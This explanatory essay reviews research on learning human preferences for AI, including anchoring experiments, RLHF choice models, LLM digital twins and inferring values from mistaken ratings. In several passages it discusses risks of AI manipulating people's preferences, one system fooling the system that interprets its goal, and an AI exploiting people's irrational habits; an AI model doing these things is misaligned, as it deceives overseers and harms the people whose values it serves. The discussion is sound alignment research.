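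A reader raised a different problem. People struggle to use a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and they may not realize it. Someone might rate a broken leg at 6 and a massacre at 10 however the question is phrased. The answers would then agree across phrasings, so the standard deviation would be small even though the mean was badly wrong. The reader wanted a model of people that learns about such errors from evidence other than their answers.

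### Does the question create the preference?

In a comment on *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a reader asked whether the hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices that they then defend. For example, someone might give a random answer about the Neanderthals and later find reasons for it. Armstrong replied, "A bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but also to contain a lot of information, since the link between phrasing and answer is not random. He added that later rationalisation doesn't matter, because nobody is going to carry out all these interventions.

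That deals with what happens after the answer. It doesn't help if people make up the first answer on the spot, and psychologists have found much evidence that they often do.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy one of them. In later experiments, participants heard unpleasant noises and then named the payment they would want for hearing them again. The last experiment replaced money with a choice between hearing a noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade.

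| What people valued | Arbitrary figure in the opening question | Average after a low figure | Average after a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | Last two digits of social security number, in dollars | $16.09 (lowest fifth) | $55.64 (highest fifth) |
| Short noises | 10¢ or 50¢ | 39.82¢ | 59.60¢ |
| Noises ten times as long | First three digits of social security number, as dollars and cents | $3.55 (lower half) | $5.76 (upper half) |
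| Noise endured to avoid the drink | 1 minute or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

The gap for the short noises did not close over nine rounds, and an auction did not remove the effect either. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) also note in *Preference Change Through Choice* that such anchors can persist through longer series of decisions.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (quoted in Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*). Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. Maniadis combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller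 than in the early studies. Financial incentives made no discernible difference. The effect therefore seems to be real, but tripled prices are probably not typical.

People's rankings were much more stable than the prices they gave. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The anchors had no detectable effect on how people ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus, or on whether they preferred it to having a finger squeezed in a vice. These two tests had only 90 and 44 participants, respectively. Partial preferences are comparisons, so these results are some evidence that their direction is stable. Their weights, which are used to settle conflicts between preferences, are less reliable.

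When two options are close, the starting question can even change which one a person prefers. A typical participant offered the drink or two minutes of noise would take the drink if they had started with the one-minute question, and the noise if they had started with the three-minute question.

Armstrong can reply that his map contains both answers and that the AI will average them, but the average depends on which questions are in the set. People who heard the short noises without any anchor asked for 43.87¢, while the midpoint between the two anchored groups is 49.71¢, and including more questions with high figures would raise the average further. Armstrong limits how long an intervention can be but does not say how to count the possible wordings, so the mean weight is not yet well defined.

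The rule that each intervention must come first also protects people less than it seems to. In one experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people about 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in rising or falling order, each time with a different noise. By the third noise, everyone had been asked about the same three figures, but those who started at 10¢ and ended at 90¢ asked for 45.3¢, while those who started at 90¢ and ended at 10¢ asked for 63.1¢. The first figure affected their answers more than the latest one, and Ariely and colleagues conclude that valuations are malleable until a person first commits to one, and stable afterwards. If so, Armstrong's "unvarnished initial reaction" is the one most open to arbitrary influence.

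*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, is a bigger problem for Armstrong's proposal. It presents three studies in which people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. In one, students first asked whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry were keener to attend for free than students first asked whether they would accept money to listen. In such cases, there may be no existing judgement for a hypothetical to reveal.

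Preference reversals affect direct comparisons too. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between two bets with the prices they set on them. In a typical pair, the safer bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result but reproduced it in 1979. Under Armstrong's definition, the choice and the price can be judgements in two different models, but the definition doesn't determine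 which bet the person prefers unless there is a reason to trust one judgement more.

Research on choice blindness, by contrast, supports his caution about follow-up questions. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive. In some trials the experimenters used a card trick to hand participants the rejected face, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, and often gave reasons that fitted only the face they had turned down. In an experiment published in 2014, people were more likely to choose the rejected face the next time if they had been led to think they had picked it before. These results cast doubt on people's explanations and later choices, but not on the first choice, which Armstrong's map records.

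### Changing the answers but not the aims

Answers can also shift when people's aims stay the same. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine on people's choices between samples of its behaviour, and it must assume a rule for how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get people to follow the assumed rule. They taught participants how a delivery game was scored and asked them to choose between short stretches of driving.

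Most algorithms assume that people prefer the stretch of driving with the higher total score, or partial return. An alternative is to assume that they prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible. Suppose each move costs a point, a coin is worth one point and reaching the goal is worth 50. Over three moves, a path that collects a coin while heading away from the goal scores −2, and one that heads straight for the goal scores −3. The first path has the higher partial return, but the second has less regret.

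Showing people the partial return or regret of each path, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards that measure. When the trained participants then played a different game, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to calculate. Changing only the question had a small effect. With nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" significantly shifted choices towards partial return compared with "Which path do you prefer?", while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead.

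Everyone had learned the same scoring, so the questions probably changed which feature of the paths people compared rather than what they wanted. This fits Armstrong's view that different phrasings evoke different partial models. It also makes the answers hard to average, because they are about different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, although buying the ticket is a mistake, and that knowing both facts is more informative than knowing either alone. An AI would do better to keep such answers separate and record which question each one answers.

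### Preferences that form during the interaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and reject the aim of measuring preferences as they are. They describe elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation" and think it implausible that AI systems could avoid influencing what people want. In their model, a person's preferences, the person's beliefs and the outside world are all part of a state that changes over time. Both the AI's actions and the way it frames options affect the next state. The AI should improve the person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is that the person, judging by their final preferences, must endorse the path that led to those preferences, within some tolerance.

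Their review of the psychology is more favorable to Armstrong than their conclusion. It suggests that choosing changes preferences mostly when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If that also holds for answering hypotheticals, a short question should change strong everyday preferences fairly little. The changes should occur mainly in weak preferences and unfamiliar cases, which Armstrong already wants to count for less.

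Armstrong's snapshot also has an advantage over judging by a person's final preferences, because an AI that changes someone enough can get them to endorse almost anything. Kanwal and Tran want bounds on manipulation for this reason, but a bound on change needs a starting point to measure from. First reactions collected before the AI has had much influence could provide that starting point, even if some of them are partly arbitrary.

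## Extracting partial preferences since 2020

To use the thought "I wish I was rich", a machine would have to find the parts of a person's brain activity that stand for "I", "rich" and the wish, and then work out in which worlds the person is rich. All of Armstrong's formal definitions assume a solution to this problem, which is called symbol grounding.

### What a person's concepts refer to

Armstrong treats grounding as an empirical question. An inner variable stands for a feature of the world to the extent that someone who knows the variable can predict the feature. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he applied this test to the philosopher John Searle's argument that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. According to Armstrong, the problem is that the thermostat's inner variables correlate poorly with temperature outside its usual surroundings. For example, a candle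 held under the sensor would throw off its reading of the room's temperature but would not mislead a person in the same room.

If someone has a concept of being rich, some pattern in their brain should track facts such as how much money they have, or how much a neighbour has when they are thinking about the neighbour. But a brain has so many neurons that an observer who can define inner variables freely can find some contrived combination that matches a bank balance for a month by chance. Armstrong's agenda calls this "symbol grounding overfitting" and says only that the variables need careful definition. One check is to see whether the same combination still matches the balance the next month.

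Even a reading that passes the test may not match anything in the person's own thinking. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) imagines someone who feels fear and disgust together only when they are cold. An observer could treat "fear plus disgust" as a single feature called "cold" and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although the person's mental models contain no such feature. But a machine looking for preferences might conclude that the person dislikes cold when they actually dislike being afraid. Armstrong thinks language reduces this risk because people define their own concepts using words they share with others, and so end up with roughly the same concepts.

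Each concept also has what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, the other concepts that usually go with it. As long as they go together, it hardly matters which of them a preference is about. In unfamiliar worlds they no longer go together, and the web may then be more useful than the original word. For example, "natural" food may not exist in a world where factories assemble every meal from molecules. But Armstrong notes that "natural" also suggests "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and a machine could still look for food with those qualities. He also considers people who reject artificial genetic modification. Some of them would accept the same crop if it came from selective breeding, while others are wary of anyone optimising living things at all, so the word alone doesn't show which view a person holds.

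A harder case came from a reader of the agenda who valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and did not see how to find out with standard machine learning. Armstrong replied that this was a symbol grounding problem and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. Connotations are little help here because, although consciousness goes with faces, speech and flinching in ordinary life, an artificial mind might have all of these without being conscious, or be conscious without any of them.

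### Why the mechanism comes without labels

In 2020 Armstrong distinguished three kinds of knowledge that an observer might have of an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation, and white-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge also includes what the parts of the algorithm mean, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". According to *Learning human preferences*, people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box knowledge of each other. They see what others do, and they use their theory of mind (their everyday understanding of other minds) to infer, for example, that somebody who freezes on stage is probably afraid.

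The same algorithm can be labelled in many ways. Suppose an observer requires only that observations update both beliefs and preferences, and that these two then feed the action selector. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" still meets the requirement. So does reducing both modules to wires that pass information along and calling the rest of the agent its action selector. This second labelling is a new form of the indifferent planner from the tea and coffee example. It is also simpler than a sensible labelling, because nobody has to specify where one module stops and another starts.

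A commenter argued that separating what an agent wants from how it acts makes the agent easier to describe. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who has made this separation needs to change only one part of the description. Armstrong replied that humans find the separation easy because they have a theory of mind, and that empirical study is needed to find out whether other kinds of mind would too. He thought richer assumptions would help, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preference go with personal crises. Each assumption rules out some absurd labellings, but people have to supply it. In his optimistic scenario a few such assumptions are enough, while in his pessimistic one beliefs, biases and preferences are so tangled that even a large number of examples cannot separate them.

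Another commenter asked what happens if no part of the agent answers to the label at all. The agent might have parameters a, b, c and d, while

preferences = f(a, b, c, d),

where f is something that onlookers compute and the agent never does. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and suggested that they might become a "natural" abstraction once people had put some effort into defining them. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because Armstrong wants to find partial preferences in the brain. If a preference exists only under an onlooker's f, a brain scan can supply the inputs, but somebody still has to choose the function.

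Armstrong wanted to practise on artificial networks before trying human brains. In *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* (October 2021), he proposed training a network to play a game while also answering questions such as how many spaceships are on the screen. If training also favoured simplicity, the network might use the same categories for both tasks. Alternatively, the network could see the game and have to advise a second player that understood only certain features. Researchers would then look for the model inside the network, using tools that show what each neuron responds to.

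The post was a plan and reported no results. A commenter pointed out that counting spaceships needs only pattern recognition, whereas a model should predict. The commenter suggested looking for parts of the network whose activity predicts the later activity of the spaceship detector, and Armstrong said he might use the idea. Another reader expected many networks to contain no model, since a program can balance a pole on a cart by moving left when the pole leans left, without representing the mass of either. The day after this post, Armstrong published another on drawing preferences from real and hypothetical psychology papers.

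### Whether a capable AI needs the help

Charlie Steiner, a sympathetic critic of the agenda, suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in the step that elicits partial preferences. To extract a comparison and the model behind it, an AI might already need a general ability to understand people as agents with beliefs and aims. Steiner compared the agenda to early image recognition, where much bigger models with far more computing power and almost no hand-designed parts eventually outperformed features that researchers had designed by hand. Armstrong's scheme also seemed to Steiner to divide the modelling of a person among a series of modules, each of which processes one judgement and retains nothing from the others, when a single explicit model of the person could keep the judgements consistent.

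Steiner did not think a big predictive model would be enough, because an AI scored only on prediction will tend towards a lower level of description than the one people use for their values. Today, "I want to be healthy" and a detailed description of working organs lead to the same choices. With better technology, someone who wants health might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants those particular organs would refuse. A commenter replied that any very capable AI will have to generalise well anyway, and that it could find the cases where its candidate interpretations differ and ask people about them. Steiner doubted that people's answers about such cases would be reliable, and Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals have the same weakness.

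In a discussion of the agenda, one researcher argued that the whole effort might be unnecessary, because a superintelligent AI will be able to figure out human preferences and programmers need only give it a reason to satisfy them. Armstrong replied that this was his aim, and that the Occam's razor result showed it to be far from trivial. The researcher accepted that an explicit preference-learning system was hard to build but thought a generally capable system would learn preferences anyway. Armstrong denied that such a system would know what humans want, because "what humans want" has no definite meaning until somebody adds assumptions. An AI can discover what humans say they want, and also what they would agree to on reflection. Armstrong is right that someone has to choose between these, but the choice may need much less theory than his agenda contains.

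In his 2019 summary of the agenda, Armstrong expected a human theory of mind to be very hard to put into an AI, and said that programmers would have to do it deliberately. His reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do effortlessly are often the hardest to program. A reader replied that recognising cats is just as effortless and as hard to spell out, yet general learning methods do it better than hand-written rules. Armstrong was willing to believe that the same methods might work for theory of mind with the right training data, although this would not settle questions that human preferences leave open.

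Stuart Russell questioned the practical importance of the impossibility result, arguing that it would be ridiculous to think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had tried to lose to his own young daughter at chess, and sometimes failed. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* (early 2023), he gave GPT-3 the same weak queen move in two settings. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win if he was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, but that he probably cared more about his daughter's enjoyment if he was playing her and hoped to encourage her. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned people's normative assumptions from text and can use them to infer goals from behaviour.

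This counts against his 2019 expectation, since nobody had written out a theory of mind for GPT-3. But some of the work may have been deliberate. A commenter got the same answers from a version trained on human feedback, while the original model gave a huge range of answers that were useless for this purpose. So the company's choice of people to give feedback, and its instructions to them, may have affected which assumptions the model applied.

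Armstrong still cautioned that the model links descriptions of behaviour to descriptions of goals, and that a machine told to "ensure human flourishing" would have an easier task if the meaning of "flourishing" could drift. A commenter thought this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled the system interpreting it. Armstrong replied that the first system could also fool the second.

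### Simulating one particular person

The example of a parent playing chess against a daughter has an obvious explanation that fits most parents, but Armstrong's agenda requires the judgements of one particular person, including their answers to questions nobody has asked them. The existing experiments closest to this use language models to simulate individuals.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated over 1,000 people in the United States. Each participant gave a two-hour interview and completed surveys and experiments, then repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that simulations built from the interviews replicated people's attitudes much better than those that used only demographic facts.

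People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, so researchers divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the same questions. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation gets 68% right, its normalised accuracy is 85%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a normalised accuracy of 86% for Park and colleagues' simulations, on General Social Survey questions whose answers the simulations had not seen.

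A second large test used questionnaires instead of interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the test's dataset, Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 Americans answered questions on their background, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and willingness to pay. The simulations, or "digital twins", had an accuracy of about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined. In many of these effects, a person's answers shift with the wording or the setting, which is information Armstrong needs.

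A program can also achieve high accuracy by predicting the most common answer. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their answers 90% of the time. A program that predicts yes for everyone, using no information about individuals, has a normalised accuracy of 0.89, slightly better than either result above.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this by asking models to fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. Some models were given a person's writing, and others the person's actual scores on five broad traits. Many stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults, and low average error did not show that they had captured the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but its success was also limited.

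*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses measures that can separate these possibilities. One checks whether people who give high answers to a single question have twins that also give high answers. Another compares a person's whole pattern of answers with the twin's. This match can look good merely because everyone rates some items higher than others. A third plots the twin's error (its answer minus the person's) against the person's answer. Perfect twins give a flat line, while twins that always give the average answer produce a slope of −1, because their answers are too high for people with low answers and too low for people with high ones.

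Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories, which differed in matters such as income, longevity and working conditions. They asked people which life they would want for themselves, a question very like Armstrong's hypotheticals. The model's choice predicted a person's answer better than another person's choice did. The model had no information about the individual, but it could do this just by picking the more popular life. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always chooses it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

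The same arithmetic applies to one person on different days. Someone who says yes on 70% of occasions matches their own earlier answer only 58% of the time, while a twin that always says yes matches it 70% of the time. Armstrong might welcome such a twin, because he wants the person's average judgement across many moments.

Twins also appeal to Armstrong because his map from questions to judgements requires each question to be the first one, and a real person can hear only one first question. Researchers can restart a twin before every question and try thousands of wordings without affecting anyone. But the results would be only as good as the twin's sensitivity to wording, which may be poor. Critics of simulated participants have found that when a small change in wording greatly changes a question's meaning, models' answers differ from people's. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained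 on responses from psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to novel questions, which are the ones Armstrong most wants to ask.

If twins become sensitive to wording, they also become more dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* that an AI trained on behaviour may mistake irrational habits for values, and that an AI that learns the habits correctly can exploit them.

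### From answers to the values behind them

A twin predicts a person's judgement but does not provide the mental model that Armstrong's map also returns. If a twin predicts that someone will offer 7 for a violin described as "handmade", the prediction does not show whether they value handmade things or just respond to the word. Researchers can inspect the twin's own workings, but these may not resemble the person's.

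Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show what an observer must know to get from answers to values. They consider a person who rates an AI's behaviour but may misunderstand it. The person cares about certain features, and each feature ω has a fixed value to them, R(ω). If λ(ω) is how much of each feature the behaviour really contains, and ε(ω) is how much the person believes it contains, then

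true value = Σ λ(ω)·R(ω)

rating = Σ ε(ω)·R(ω).

The observer knows the ratings, the features, λ and ε, and has to find R. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

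The second and fourth stories give two equations, n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, where n is the value of non-linear telling and m is the value of moral lessons. So n = 2 and m = −1. The other stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how much the child would like any story whose features the observer knows. Three ratings would be enough if the observer also knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, because that assumption replaces the third story's rating.

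The method fails when the person never notices a feature that matters. Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. The ratings don't depend on how the person values flaws, so an AI could infer that the person likes them. Adding one piece of code in which the person does spot a flaw solves the problem. The person still misreads the other piece, but the AI's inference accounts for the known misreading. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the person's values if the real features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features that the person believes they see in the examples.

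This model is closely related to partial preferences. If two situations differ only by one unit of one feature, their values differ by R(ω), whatever the background. That is a partial preference with weight R(ω). A limitation is that the weight cannot depend on the background, so representing someone who likes scary stories only in daylight requires a separate feature for daytime scariness.

The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because it assumes that the observer already knows how the person sees the world. Lang and Forré point out that one can always describe a person with a single feature called "goodness" that fits every rating, but this doesn't help, because specifying the feature would require already knowing the person's values. In practice, they propose taking the features from inside a large AI model. A second version of the model would represent what the person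 believes. This could be the model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy with similar blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Language models can imitate particular people in their output, but Lang and Forré say it is unclear whether the imitation extends to the models' internal representations.

The brain evidence they cite is encouraging but indirect. Researchers trained a model to predict what people do in psychology experiments, and found that its internal representations also predicted people's neural activity during the same task. This correlation does not show which signals represent the two options a person is comparing, or which option the person thinks is better and by how much. When a commenter on *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* doubted that anyone would have brain scanners good enough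 for this work, Armstrong said he hoped that by the time such scanners existed, people would know what to look for.
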